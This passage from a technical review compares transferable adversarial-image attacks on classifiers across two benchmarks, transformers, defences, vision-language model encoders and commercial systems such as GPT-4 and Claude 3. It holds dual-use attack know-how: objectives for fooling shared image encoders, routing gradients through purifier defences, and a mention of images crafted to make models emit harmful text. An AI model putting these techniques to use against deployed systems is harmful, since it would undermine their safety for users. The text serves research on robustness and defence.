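This doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' VGG-16 plots, in which the aggregate gradient is more concentrated on the object than the gradient at the clean image. The masked copies keep the object's outline, so an average over them might follow the object even if the upper layers had learned little. FIA's success rates are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how the mask looks.

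Researchers could also apply the sanity check to the attack itself by randomising only the layers above the attacked one, recomputing the mask on the same 30 copies, and running the attack as before. The averaging, the architecture and the lower layers would stay the same, so a fall in transfer would measure the contribution of the trained upper layers.

Dependence on the baseline is a more serious problem for an explanation than for an attack. An attacker only needs weights that work, and can choose the baseline, like the layer, by testing options on a spare network. The baseline is therefore one more setting that an attack's inventors can tune in its favour.

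An attack can also work despite errors in the weights that would spoil an explanation. If all weights had the same size and a random 10% had the wrong sign, their cosine similarity with the correct weights would still be 0.8. Errors shared by many neurons, such as all those that respond to the grass behind a cow, are more harmful because they do not cancel out.

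## Independent comparisons under shared settings

Most of the results so far come from researchers introducing their own attacks. They chose the layer, the number of steps and the attacks to compare against, and papers sometimes report very different figures for the same attack. A benchmark avoids some of this variation by running many attacks under the same settings. Two large benchmarks include FIA and NAA, and both use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the usual limit of 16 on the change to each pixel. FIA and NAA are far ahead of the older feature-level attacks in one benchmark but barely beat MI-FGSM in the other.

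### Two benchmarks, two rankings

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, an expanded version of their earlier study, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They picked about five images per class that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly. They sorted the attacks into five families and implemented only the main idea of each attack, leaving out its inventors' additions. They ran each attack for enough steps to converge. Their baseline, PGD, takes the same kind of step as I-FGSM.

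These are the success rates on the three convolutional victims:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 65.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| DIM | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 89.3 |
| Activation Attack | 61.8 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| TAP | 77.0 | 77.6 | 50.3 | 68.3 |
| ILA | 94.5 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| NAA | 96.7 | 95.3 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
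| FIA | 97.5 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 94.3 |

FIA and NAA led the feature-level family. On average they also beat every attack that transforms the input, of which DIM was the best.

The Activation Attack did worse than PGD. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its plain feature loss, which omits the cross-entropy loss that TAP and ILA use. But FIA and NAA don't optimise cross-entropy either, and they did best. They weight features using the correct class's logit, so the Activation Attack may do worse because its loss includes no information about the classifier's decision. It also pulls the image towards one particular photograph, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

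Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images and ten steps in their 2026 benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, most of which they built on MI-FGSM. Their average covers 13 networks: the surrogate, seven other normally trained networks and five defences. The averages they print for the feature-level attacks do not match the individual results. For example, they give FIA 38.6%, but its 13 results average 41.0%. The averages below therefore come from the individual results.

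| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of all 13 | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| NAA | 84.7 | 40.6 | 36.9 |
| FIA | 98.0 | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| FMAA | 98.3 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| DANAA | 96.8 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| RPA | 95.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| ILPD | 97.9 | 62.5 | 59.6 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 71.1 | 68.9 |

TAP, a 2018 attack that uses no mask, had an average success rate of more than 46% over the 13 networks, higher than both FIA and NAA. On VGG-16 it succeeded on over 93% of images, compared with 71.2% for FIA and 61.6% for NAA. ILA averaged 39.4%, about one percentage point above MI-FGSM.

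Taken alone, the first benchmark suggests that weighting features by their effect on the decision helps a great deal. The second suggests that only the later weighting methods help, while the original ones make almost no difference.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

The averages in the second benchmark are so low because most of its victims are transformers or have defences. The choice of victims does not explain why the attacks rank differently in the two benchmarks, because the benchmarks disagree just as much on Inception-v3, which is a victim in both. The table compares each attack with MI-FGSM on that network.

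| Attack | First benchmark | Lead over MI-FGSM | Second benchmark | Lead over MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.8 | – | 37.4 | – |
| DIM | 69.8 | 14.0 | 57.1 | 19.7 |
| TAP | 50.3 | −5.5 | 64.8 | 27.4 |
| ILA | 72.3 | 16.5 | 33.4 | −4.0 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| FIA | 88.4 | 32.6 | 40.2 | 2.8 |

Attacks generally transferred better in the first benchmark. PGD misled Inception-v3 on 43.6% of images there, while I-FGSM, which is nearly the same attack, misled it on 17.7% in the second. The two groups may have used copies of ResNet-50 with different training. They also prepared the images differently: Zhao and colleagues used 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v3, and Wang and colleagues resized everything to 224 by 224. A general advantage of this kind should help all the attacks, so it probably does not explain why FIA's lead over MI-FGSM drops from 33 points to 3 while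 DIM keeps a similar lead and TAP moves 33 points the other way.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks based on momentum reach their best results within ten steps and may then get worse, whereas attacks in the other families can still be improving. A limit of ten steps therefore favours MI-FGSM. The limit probably doesn't fully explain FIA's result, because FIA's inventors also used ten steps and still found it far ahead of MI-FGSM.

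The choice of layer is a more likely cause. NAA's inventors chose layers for three Inception-type networks and for ResNet-v2-152, where Jin and colleagues list the layer as the end of the second of four blocks. Neither group chose one for ResNet-50, so anyone who runs NAA on that network has to pick one. Zhao and colleagues attacked the corresponding stage of ResNet-50 and found that the last stage worked much worse. Wang and colleagues leave such settings to their published code. If they attacked a later layer, that would weaken FIA and NAA but not TAP, which sums distances over many layers.

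Some results also suggest a problem with how the second benchmark ran these attacks. NAA failed on 15.3% of images against the surrogate itself, ResNet-50, where differences between networks cannot be the cause. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the same surrogate, FIA averaged 78.1% on other convolutional networks, and RPA was less than 6 points better. In the second benchmark the gap is 19 points, although RPA differs from FIA mainly in blacking out patches instead of single pixels. Some of the progress since FIA that the benchmark shows may therefore come from a weak run of FIA.

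ILA's lead of one point over MI-FGSM is also smaller than earlier results would suggest. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) reports that ILA, applied to I-FGSM's images at a limit of 16, misled ten other ImageNet networks on 87.5% of images on average. The lowest of the ten figures was 73.1%, whereas ILA's best result in the second benchmark on any network except the surrogate was 68.7%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, BlackboxBench's *leaderboard cifar10* lists an average of 41.5% for ILA, compared with 23.9% for what appears to be the attack it started from.

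The first benchmark's result for TAP differs from the others. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) found that TAP transferred better than MI-FGSM, PGD and I-FGSM on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 out of 255. Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its main idea, which may have removed TAP's smoothing term, and they probably ran it without momentum.

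The first benchmark seems to understate TAP, and the second seems to understate FIA, NAA and ILA. On Inception-v3, FIA leads MI-FGSM by 33 points and TAP leads it by 27, if we take each attack's lead from the benchmark where that attack did better. This comparison is rough, because a lead is harder to gain when MI-FGSM already does well, but it puts FIA and TAP much closer together than either ranking suggests. Running one group's code on the other group's networks would resolve most of the disagreement.

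Zhao and colleagues found NAA only two points behind FIA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so gradients from darkened images can evidently work on ResNet-50. NAA was far weaker than FIA on the same network in Yang and colleagues' tests, but weak results like these are more likely due to settings.

### New plus old against old

In the first version of their study, Zhao and colleagues found that half of the earlier papers used a comparison that was almost certain to favor the new attack. In those papers, researchers added their new attack to an old one and showed that the combination beat the old attack alone. This shows that the new idea adds something, but not that it is better than the old one. The combination also usually involves more work.

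Their example is TIM, which makes an attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image. Its inventors tested it in combination with DIM but did not compare the two. When Zhao and colleagues did, DIM performed better on all three convolutional victim models, scoring 69.8% to TIM's 63.0% on Inception-v3. DIM also did better in the second benchmark, averaging 49.6% to TIM's 38.8%.

The main papers on weighted features mostly avoid this fault. Jin and colleagues, for instance, report results for each attack alone and then add DIM and the patch technique to all of them, including MI-FGSM.

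Testing each idea alone doesn't show how attacks perform in combination, which is how an attacker will normally use them. Which of two attacks performs better can change when both get the same additions, as happened to NRDM and MI-FGSM in tests by NAA's inventors. Another benchmark from 2023, which Zhao and colleagues name as the work closest to theirs, looked for the strongest combination of attacks instead. Testing combinations is necessary to learn what a victim model has to withstand, but finding out whether a mask helps still requires the isolated comparison.

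### Equal steps and equal computation

Two attacks that take ten steps may require very different amounts of computation. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while other attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step. Using more copies nearly always improves the attack.

Zhao and colleagues tested how the number of image copies an attack uses affects its success rate, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. With 20 copies each, DIM succeeded on 76.5% of images and variance tuning, which samples noisy copies around the current image, succeeded on 68.6%. With one copy, DIM reached only 65.4%, which made variance tuning look like an improvement. In the papers that introduced three later attacks, the new method used several copies and DIM used only one.

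They suggest that DIM performs best because its copies are more varied. To measure variety, they recorded how much each transformation changes the logit of the predicted class. The change was 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for TIM and −0.035 for Admix, which blends in a little of another picture. DIM ranks first and Admix last on this measure, as they do on success rate. The explanation is otherwise weak, because DIM's figure is more than a hundred times TIM's but its success rate is only slightly higher.

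The second benchmark has a milder version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues fix the number of steps but not the number of gradients at each step. DEM, which averages over several randomly resized copies much like DIM's, scored 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM. Admix scored between the two, at 56.6%. Wang and colleagues point out that several later attacks do not beat DEM even though they also use many copies.

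FIA and NAA need little computation by this standard, about 40 gradients per image, whereas DIM with 20 copies would need 200 for ten steps. Even 40 overstates the computation, because the ten steps of a masked attack pass only through the layers below the mask. When a table lists FIA beside an attack that uses hundreds of gradients per image, FIA has the smaller budget.

Huang and Kong controlled the number of gradient computations more carefully when they tested TAIG. In one experiment they gave every method 3,000 per image, and in another they re-ran a competing attack based on variance tuning with as many gradients as TAIG used. A fair test also has to let each attack use its gradients in the way that suits it best. MI-FGSM gets worse if it uses extra gradients for extra steps, so it would need to use them on copies of the image instead, while FIA's mask gains little beyond 30 copies.

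Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack has peaked or is still improving. For attacks that use a mask, the plot would also have to include the gradients computed before the first step.

### Rivals that nobody ran

A new attack can also look strong because its inventors left an older one out of their comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared NAA with MI-FGSM, NRDM, FDA and FIA. Jin and colleagues used the same four baselines plus NAA. Neither paper included TAP, which may be the strongest early feature-level attack on ResNet-50 if the second benchmark is right.

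Wang and colleagues found the same thing in other families. Variance tuning, added to MI-FGSM, averaged 52.7%. Several later attacks that also refine the gradient did worse, including AI-FGTM at 36.3%, which is below plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues also criticise papers that introduce an input transformation and compare it only with attacks that refine the gradient. Input transformations tend to do better as a group, so outperforming those attacks is little evidence that the new transformation is better than existing ones.

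Neither benchmark ran NRDM or FDA. NRDM is the purest unweighted attack because it only maximises feature distance, and with enough steps it came close to FIA on some victims. The Activation Attack is a poor substitute because it pushes features towards those of a photograph from another class. TAP and ILA also rely on the classification loss or on a first attack. The most direct evidence on filtering would come from comparing plain feature distance with weighted features under independently chosen settings, and that comparison is still missing.

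### Feature-level attacks and other families

The second benchmark also allows a comparison between attack families. For each family, the table gives the best attack that uses ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

| What the attack changes | Best attack | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The input, by transforming it before computing gradients | OPS | 91.2 |
| The surrogate itself | DRA | 86.4 |
| The way the search follows gradients | MEF | 77.5 |
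| The search, replaced by a trained generator | LTP | 75.1 |
| The objective, including all feature-level attacks | BFA | 71.1 |

OPS combines transformations of the input with random perturbations. Its average success rate is well above those of the feature-level attacks. On Inception-v3 it succeeded on 98.7% of images, compared with 84.8% for BFA and 40.2% for FIA. LTP does slightly better than OPS on three of the normally trained victim networks, and DRA does clearly better on two of the defences. DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how images of each class are distributed. MEF searches for adversarial images in flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little.

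These results mean that filtering features is not the most effective single way known to improve transfer. The best attacks in the other families do better, although they leave the classification loss or the surrogate's features unweighted. However, a ranking at equal steps favours attacks that do more computation at each step. Wang and colleagues also tested the families separately, whereas an attacker can combine a mask with a transformation. In the FIA paper, adding DIM and the patch technique to FIA gained up to 11 points on normally trained victims.

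LTP trains a generator, a separate network that produces the pixel changes, to maximise the distance between clean and adversarial feature maps. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this objective is unweighted, like NRDM's, yet LTP scored higher than BFA and every other feature-level attack that works on one image at a time. A generator has to learn changes that work on many images, which may stop it from relying on changes that happen to move the features of one image. If so, training on many images is an alternative to a mask for correcting this weakness of plain distance.

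Zhao and colleagues also found that generators trained on features tend to beat generators trained on the output. Their figures at a limit of 16 only partly support this. On the three convolutional victims, the feature-trained generators GAPF and BIA averaged 99.5% and 94.4%, while the output-trained generators CDA and GAP averaged 98.7% and 78.2%. The difference within each pair is larger than the difference between the best generators of the two pairs.

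### Different visibility under the same limit

Both benchmarks fix the pixel limit, which controls only the largest change to any one value. Zhao and colleagues also used five broader measures of visible difference, and almost every transfer attack did worse than PGD on them. Some of these measures work directly on pixels, such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared change. Others compare local patterns of brightness and contrast, the colours as people perceive them, or the features that a trained network extracts. The scores differed widely between attacks. In the first version of the study, Zhao and colleagues describe success and stealth as negatively correlated.

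A short calculation shows how much room the limit allows. If $r$ is the square root of the average squared change to a colour value, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{r},$$

in decibels, and a higher figure means a less visible change. An attack that moves every value by the full 16 has $r = 16$ and a PSNR of 24.0. An attack that moves every value by 8 has a PSNR of 30.1. Both respect the limit of 16, but the first makes a total change twice as large.

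A larger total change can also raise an attack's success rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study which found that, under one limit on the largest change, transfer was surprisingly well correlated with total change. When an attack's steps consistently move in the same direction, more values reach the limit. Momentum has this effect, and a mask that keeps the same weights throughout might have it too. Some of FIA's advantage over PGD could therefore come from using more of the permitted change rather than from choosing better features, and the published success rates are not enough to separate the two effects.

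LPIPS, the learned measure among the five, may give worse scores to feature-level attacks than to others. It compares two images by the features of a trained network, and a feature-level attack deliberately changes such features. A poor LPIPS score could therefore reflect the attack's objective as much as what a person would notice. This is a good reason to use several measures and also ask people, as Zhao and colleagues did.

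Zhao and colleagues could tell which attack had produced an image from its visual features alone. The attacks also differed in the wrong classes they tended to produce. A defender might use either difference to identify the attack, even when the change to the image is too slight for a person to object to.

They repeated their main comparison at a limit of 8 and found consistent patterns, so the ranking does not depend on the generous limit of 16. But every attack still had the same limit, so the more visible ones kept their advantage. A stricter comparison would lower each attack's limit separately until all the images were equally hard to notice, then count how many misled the victim model.

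## Tests against defences, transformers and deployed systems

An attack can have a good average over many victims and still fail on some of them. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Some attacks that gained several points on the convolutional networks gained almost nothing on the transformers and defences, which differ most from ResNet-50.

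### Vision transformers as victims

The four transformers were ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. In ViT and PiT, every patch of the image can use information from every other patch from the first layer on. Visformer and Swin are closer to convolutional networks, because Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers and Swin lets a patch use information only from patches in the same small window. The table shows success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

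| Attack | Average of three convolutional victims | ViT | PiT | Average of Visformer and Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 27.2 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 33.2 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 19.5 | 29.6 | 37.8 |
| DANAA | 79.6 | 23.4 | 36.0 | 53.0 |
| RPA | 82.7 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 62.8 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 44.6 | 60.7 | 68.5 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 43.7 | 64.9 | 84.6 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 84.1 |
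| OPS (no feature objective) | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

FIA beat MI-FGSM on the convolutional victims and on Visformer and Swin, but fell slightly behind it on ViT and PiT. FIA's mask may pick out features that only networks with local processing share, but this would not explain NAA's results. NAA's mask also comes from ResNet-50, yet its lead over MI-FGSM was larger on ViT and PiT than on the convolutional victims. FIA and NAA were probably weaker in this benchmark than they can be, so I would not draw strong conclusions from differences of a few points.

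The gaps between the later attacks are wider. RPA and ILPD did about equally well on convolutional victims, but ILPD was 9 points ahead on ViT and 13 on PiT. P2FA led BFA on convolutional victims but trailed it by 9 points on ViT. An attacker who tuned on spare convolutional networks could therefore pick the weaker attack for a transformer.

### Why a convolutional mask may fit a transformer poorly

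Convolutional networks and transformers process pixels differently. A convolutional filter can detect a fine pattern anywhere in the image. A vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches turns each patch into a list of weighted sums over all its pixels. If the weights in a sum vary slowly across the patch, a chessboard pattern of changes nearly cancels out. The same pattern could strongly affect a small convolutional filter that compares neighbouring pixels, and a mask computed on the convolutional network would fully reflect that effect.

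Transformers also combine information from different places in a way that depends on the image. Each patch $i$ has three lists of numbers, called its query $q_i$, key $k_i$ and value $v_i$. An attention step computes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ say how much patch $i$ takes from patch $j$. A perturbation can change the output through the values or by redirecting the attention. In a convolutional network the mixing weights are fixed after training, so a mask computed there has no information about what would redirect a transformer's attention.

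In the benchmark, transformer surrogates only sometimes did much better against other transformers, which suggests that architecture is not the main obstacle. ATT, an attack designed for transformers, used ViT as its surrogate and misled PiT on 68.3% of images, Visformer on 75.0% and Swin on 81.6%. BFA, using ResNet-50, did better on all three. LL2S, another transformer attack, beat BFA on PiT and Swin but not on Visformer. FDAP, which makes the middle-layer features of a transformer less diverse, averaged 46.4% on the same three models.

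Adding convolutional surrogates helped less than choosing a better attack. An attack that averaged the outputs of four convolutional networks misled the four transformers on 54.4% of images on average, compared with 73.5% for BFA with ResNet-50 alone.

There is also a theoretical argument that architecture matters less than one might think. In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derived an upper limit on how much the loss can differ between surrogate and victim on an adversarial image. Write $D(x)$ for the victim's loss minus the surrogate's loss on a clean image, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. One part of the limit depends on how the two networks differ:

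$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D(x)^2 + C \, \|\delta\|_2^2 \, \|\nabla D(x)\|_2^2 \right], \qquad C \le 1$$

The rest depends on the surrogate's first and second derivatives at the adversarial image. Fan and colleagues expect the part above to be small whenever both networks predict well on clean images, because networks with similar predictions should have similar gradients. They conclude that a surrogate does not need to resemble the victim in architecture or training data.

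I find this unconvincing at the perturbation sizes in these experiments. If all 150,000 values change by 16/255, then $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is about 593, so even a slight difference in gradients can dominate the limit. The theorem assumes a small perturbation. The artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues also show that networks can make similar predictions without having similar weaknesses.

### dSVA: features from networks trained without labels

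Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), suspected that training on labels was part of why attacks transfer poorly between networks. A network trained on labels can discard features that do not help it tell the classes apart, whereas a self-supervised network learns from the images alone and may keep more of the features that other networks also use.

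The dSVA attack uses two transformers, DINO and MAE. DINO was trained to give matching outputs for different views of the same photograph, and tends to represent overall shapes. MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches, and tends to represent local texture. Like LTP, dSVA trains a generator, using a single pass through the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Training lowers the cosine similarity between the features of clean and adversarial images in both transformers.

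An attention map guides the training. Both transformers add to the patches a special token that collects information about the whole image. Averaging its attention over the $H$ parallel attention heads gives one weight per patch:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{\text{token},\, j}$$

For each transformer, the generator then minimises

$$\cos\left( S \odot F(x), \; S \odot F(x') \right),$$

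where $F$ gives the features of all patches, and the two losses count equally. If the cosine covers all patches together, patch $j$ counts in proportion to $S_j^2$. If it were computed patch by patch, $S_j$ would cancel and the map would do nothing. The published formula also multiplies $S$ by 100, but a cosine does not change when both of its arguments are multiplied by the same positive number.

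This is a soft mask, but a cruder one than FIA's. It has one positive weight per patch, so it specifies where to disturb the image but not which features to change there or in which direction. It also does not measure an effect on classification, because neither network has class logits.

Wu and colleagues compared dSVA with two older generators, CDA and BIA, at a perturbation limit of 10 out of 255. CDA trains on a network's output, while BIA trains on its features. The table shows each generator's average results against six convolutional networks, five transformers and six adversarially trained convolutional networks.

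| Generator and surrogate | Convolutional | Transformers | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA, DenseNet-169 | 83.9 | 22.9 | 52.1 |
| CDA, DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| BIA, transformer trained on labels | 34.5 | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| CDA, transformer trained on labels | 84.7 | 63.6 | 61.1 |
| dSVA, DINO only | 78.8 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| dSVA, MAE only | 83.4 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| dSVA, both | 91.7 | 63.6 | 73.3 |

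With both networks, dSVA had the highest averages on convolutional and adversarially trained victims. On the transformers it tied with CDA, which attacked the output of one transformer trained on labels, so the results do not show that attacks on self-supervised features transfer better to other transformers. The way a surrogate was trained does matter for attacks on its features, since BIA did very badly when its surrogate was the transformer trained on labels.

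In the ablations, the versions with DINO or MAE beat the version with a label-trained transformer on every victim model under identical conditions. Attention maps from DINO or MAE alone strengthened the attack, but those from the label-trained transformer weakened it. Wu and colleagues describe that network's maps as noisier, collapsing into uniform patterns in the deeper layers. This suggests that a mask can weaken the attack if it highlights the wrong regions. With DINO and MAE together, the maps sometimes slightly reduced the success rate, mainly where it was already high.

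Attacks on convolutional surrogates usually transfer best from middle layers, whereas dSVA's transfer tended to improve with depth up to the second-last layer and dropped at the last. Within a layer, DINO's keys and MAE's queries were better targets than the full output. Wu and colleagues chose these settings using success rates on the same victim models as in their main results, which probably overstates dSVA's performance somewhat.

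The 2026 benchmark retested dSVA and found lower success rates on several of the same victims, even though it used a limit of 16 and the original tests used 10. Success was 36.5% on PiT, compared with 50.5% in the original tests, and 66.1% on Visformer, compared with 81.4%. LTP, another generator trained on feature distance, averaged 78.9% across the benchmark's four transformers, while dSVA averaged 53.0%. The benchmark's default surrogate is ResNet-50, so LTP's result suggests that convolutional features can be enough to fool transformers.

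### Five defences

The benchmark's defences work in different ways:

- Adversarial training (AT) trains the classifier on adversarial images made against it as it learns.
- Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.
- The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a network that cleans the image before classification.
- The neural representation purifier (NRP) also cleans the image first, using a network trained on images from an attack that maximises feature distance.
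- DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into natural pictures.

These are the success rates, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | AT | RS | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| FIA | 41.1 | 28.0 | 19.2 | 58.4 | 12.1 |
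| NAA | 40.3 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 52.7 | 12.6 |
| RPA | 45.0 | 33.2 | 58.3 | 70.8 | 23.6 |
| ILPD | 43.8 | 32.5 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 28.1 |
| BFA | 44.6 | 33.0 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| P2FA | 43.9 | 32.2 | 66.3 | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| PI-FGSM | 42.1 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 38.3 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The adversarial training column is easy to misread because its success rates probably include clean images that the network already gets wrong. Even I-FGSM, a weak attack, scored nearly 40% there, and hardly any attack in the benchmark scored below 39%, which is probably close to the network's error rate on clean images. If that error rate is 39%, BFA changed the answer on only about 9% of the images the network would otherwise have classified correctly. DRA, which retrains the surrogate, changed it on about half. The smoothing column looks similar,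 with a floor near 26%.

Feature-level attacks did better in earlier tests on adversarially trained Inception networks. Those networks were mostly trained on adversarial images made in a single step or on other networks, which is a weaker defence. Their results should be reported separately from those on the benchmark's network, although both are often grouped under "adversarially trained models". dSVA averaged 73.3% on the networks with the weaker defence, but only 42.5% on the benchmark's network, about 3 points above I-FGSM.

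Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it does not reach this far. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation that moves every value by 16/255 has length 24.3. The smoothed classifier's resistance to most of these attacks is therefore something the benchmark measured, and DRA's 85.7% is no contradiction of the guarantee.

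Feature-level attacks are least successful against DiffPure. PI-FGSM, which spreads changes over small patches of pixels and has no feature objective, misled it more often than any feature-level attack in the table. TIM, which smooths the gradient, reached 32.3% against it, although TIM did much worse than most feature-level attacks on undefended victims. Broad, smooth changes may survive the noise DiffPure adds better than fine ones do, so the shape of a perturbation in pixels may matter as much against this defence as the features it was meant to disturb.

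Clean errors have little effect on targeted success rates, because a network rarely assigns an unmodified image to one particular wrong class by accident. CFM, the attack that mixes in features of clean images, produced the chosen class for an average of 42.4% of images across the four transformers and for 54.2% against HGD. Its success rate was 0.2% against adversarial training and less than 1% against smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. BFA, the best untargeted feature-level attack, reached only 24.8% on the surrogate and at most 5.8% on any other victim.

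Wang and colleagues conclude that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing logits in targeted attacks, but their figures support this for CFM and not in general. FFT, which strengthens the target class's features in a middle layer and suppresses those of the original class, had an average success rate of 6.3% on the victim models other than the surrogate, compared with 11.2% for a simple attack on the target's logit.

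The targeted success rate listed for OPS on the adversarially trained network, 45.2%, looks wrong because it is well above the 19.7% listed for undefended VGG-16. It is also close to the adversarially trained network's usual rate of misclassification, so it may include images assigned to any wrong class, not just the target class.

### Defences that act on features

HGD turns the feature-level attack around. It trains a denoiser $G$ to minimise a distance between features,

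$$\left\| h(G(x')) - h(x) \right\|,$$

where NRDM changes pixels to maximise one. The reason for comparing features instead of pixels is that a denoiser can leave a small error in the pixels that grows as it passes through the layers.

In the benchmark, HGD stopped weak attacks but not strong ones. I-FGSM succeeded only 5.9% of the time against it, while BFA succeeded 78.0% of the time, close to its 84.8% against undefended Inception-v3. A denoiser learns from examples of perturbations, so it would probably struggle with perturbations unlike those it has seen.

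NRP's results are harder to explain. It was trained on images from an attack on features, yet BFA and P2FA each misled it on nearly 80% of images. dSVA misled it on only 15.3%, the lowest rate among the benchmark's generators. dSVA's feature-distance objective cannot fully explain this low rate, because LTP has one too and reached 69.8%. Each defence may also protect a different classifier, so the columns cannot be used to rank the defences.

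Another idea is to suppress channels that do not matter for the predicted class. This should do little against a weighted attack. In the two-pixel example, the correct class's score depended only on $r$, so deleting the irrelevant feature $u$ does not change that score, and lowering both pixels still reduces it from 2 to 1.8. Suppression can help only if the supposedly irrelevant channels affect the output under attack. Even then, the defence must identify them correctly on an image altered to mislead the network.

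Feature denoising inside the network and adversarial training on hidden layers go further, because they change which perturbations the later layers learn to tolerate. But training on edited activations may still miss changes that a real adversarial image can produce.

Wang and colleagues computed the feature-level attacks on ResNet-50 alone, without any of the defences. An attacker who knows about a purifier can include a copy of it in the surrogate and compute gradients through it, or average over its random noise. The low figures for DiffPure and smoothing are therefore evidence of robustness only against attackers who do not know about the defence.

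### Image encoders shared by vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words, so it may have no list of classes and no classification loss for an attack to increase. It does have an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Developers often take this encoder from a model such as CLIP, which was trained to give a photograph and its caption similar lists of numbers.

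An attacker can work on the encoder $E$ alone, with one of two objectives:

$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\left(E(x'), E(x)\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{x'} \; \cos\left(E(x'), E(x_t)\right)$$

The first moves the image's features away from their clean values, as NRDM does, and the second moves them towards those of another image $x_t$, as the Activation Attack does. Neither needs a soft mask. FIA's mask would need a substitute for the class logit, such as the similarity between the image and a caption.

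Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between these models to the shared space that contrastive training on images and captions produces. Transfer is easiest when the victim is built on the same encoder that the attacker used, because the altered features then reach the victim's language model exactly as the attacker computed them. Success in this case is weak evidence that separately trained encoders share weaknesses.

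If the target uses a different encoder, it is again uncertain whether the attack will transfer. Attacking the encoder might still help, because the attack cannot overfit to the surrogate's language model or to the component that connects the encoder to it. Gupta and colleagues located the failure in that connecting component when images designed to make one model produce harmful text did not work on others.

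The model under attack also gets information from the text, so changing only the image may not change its answer. Wang and colleagues note that attacks often transfer less well when they don't sufficiently account for how image and text interact. One attack, VLATTACK, searches for changes to the image and text together.

### Commercial systems

Fan and colleagues tested their attack, TPA, on Google's vision service, search engines, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and report that it transferred better than rival attacks. TPA increases the classification loss while keeping the gradient small at random points around the adversarial image, so it is not a feature-level attack. The result is some evidence that attacks made on local classifiers can affect deployed systems, but not that filtering features helps. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are old models, and an attack that works on them may not work on their successors.

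Fan and colleagues also describe TPA as the first transfer attack to average 90% against transformers. That figure depends on a setup in which the baseline, MI-FGSM, was already strong. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their MI-FGSM misled ViT on 43.1% of images and Swin on 55.9%, while the 2026 benchmark found 14.5% and 28.1%. Different pretrained weights may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Because results vary this much between laboratories even on public networks, neither set of figures is a good predictor of results against a service whose network is private.

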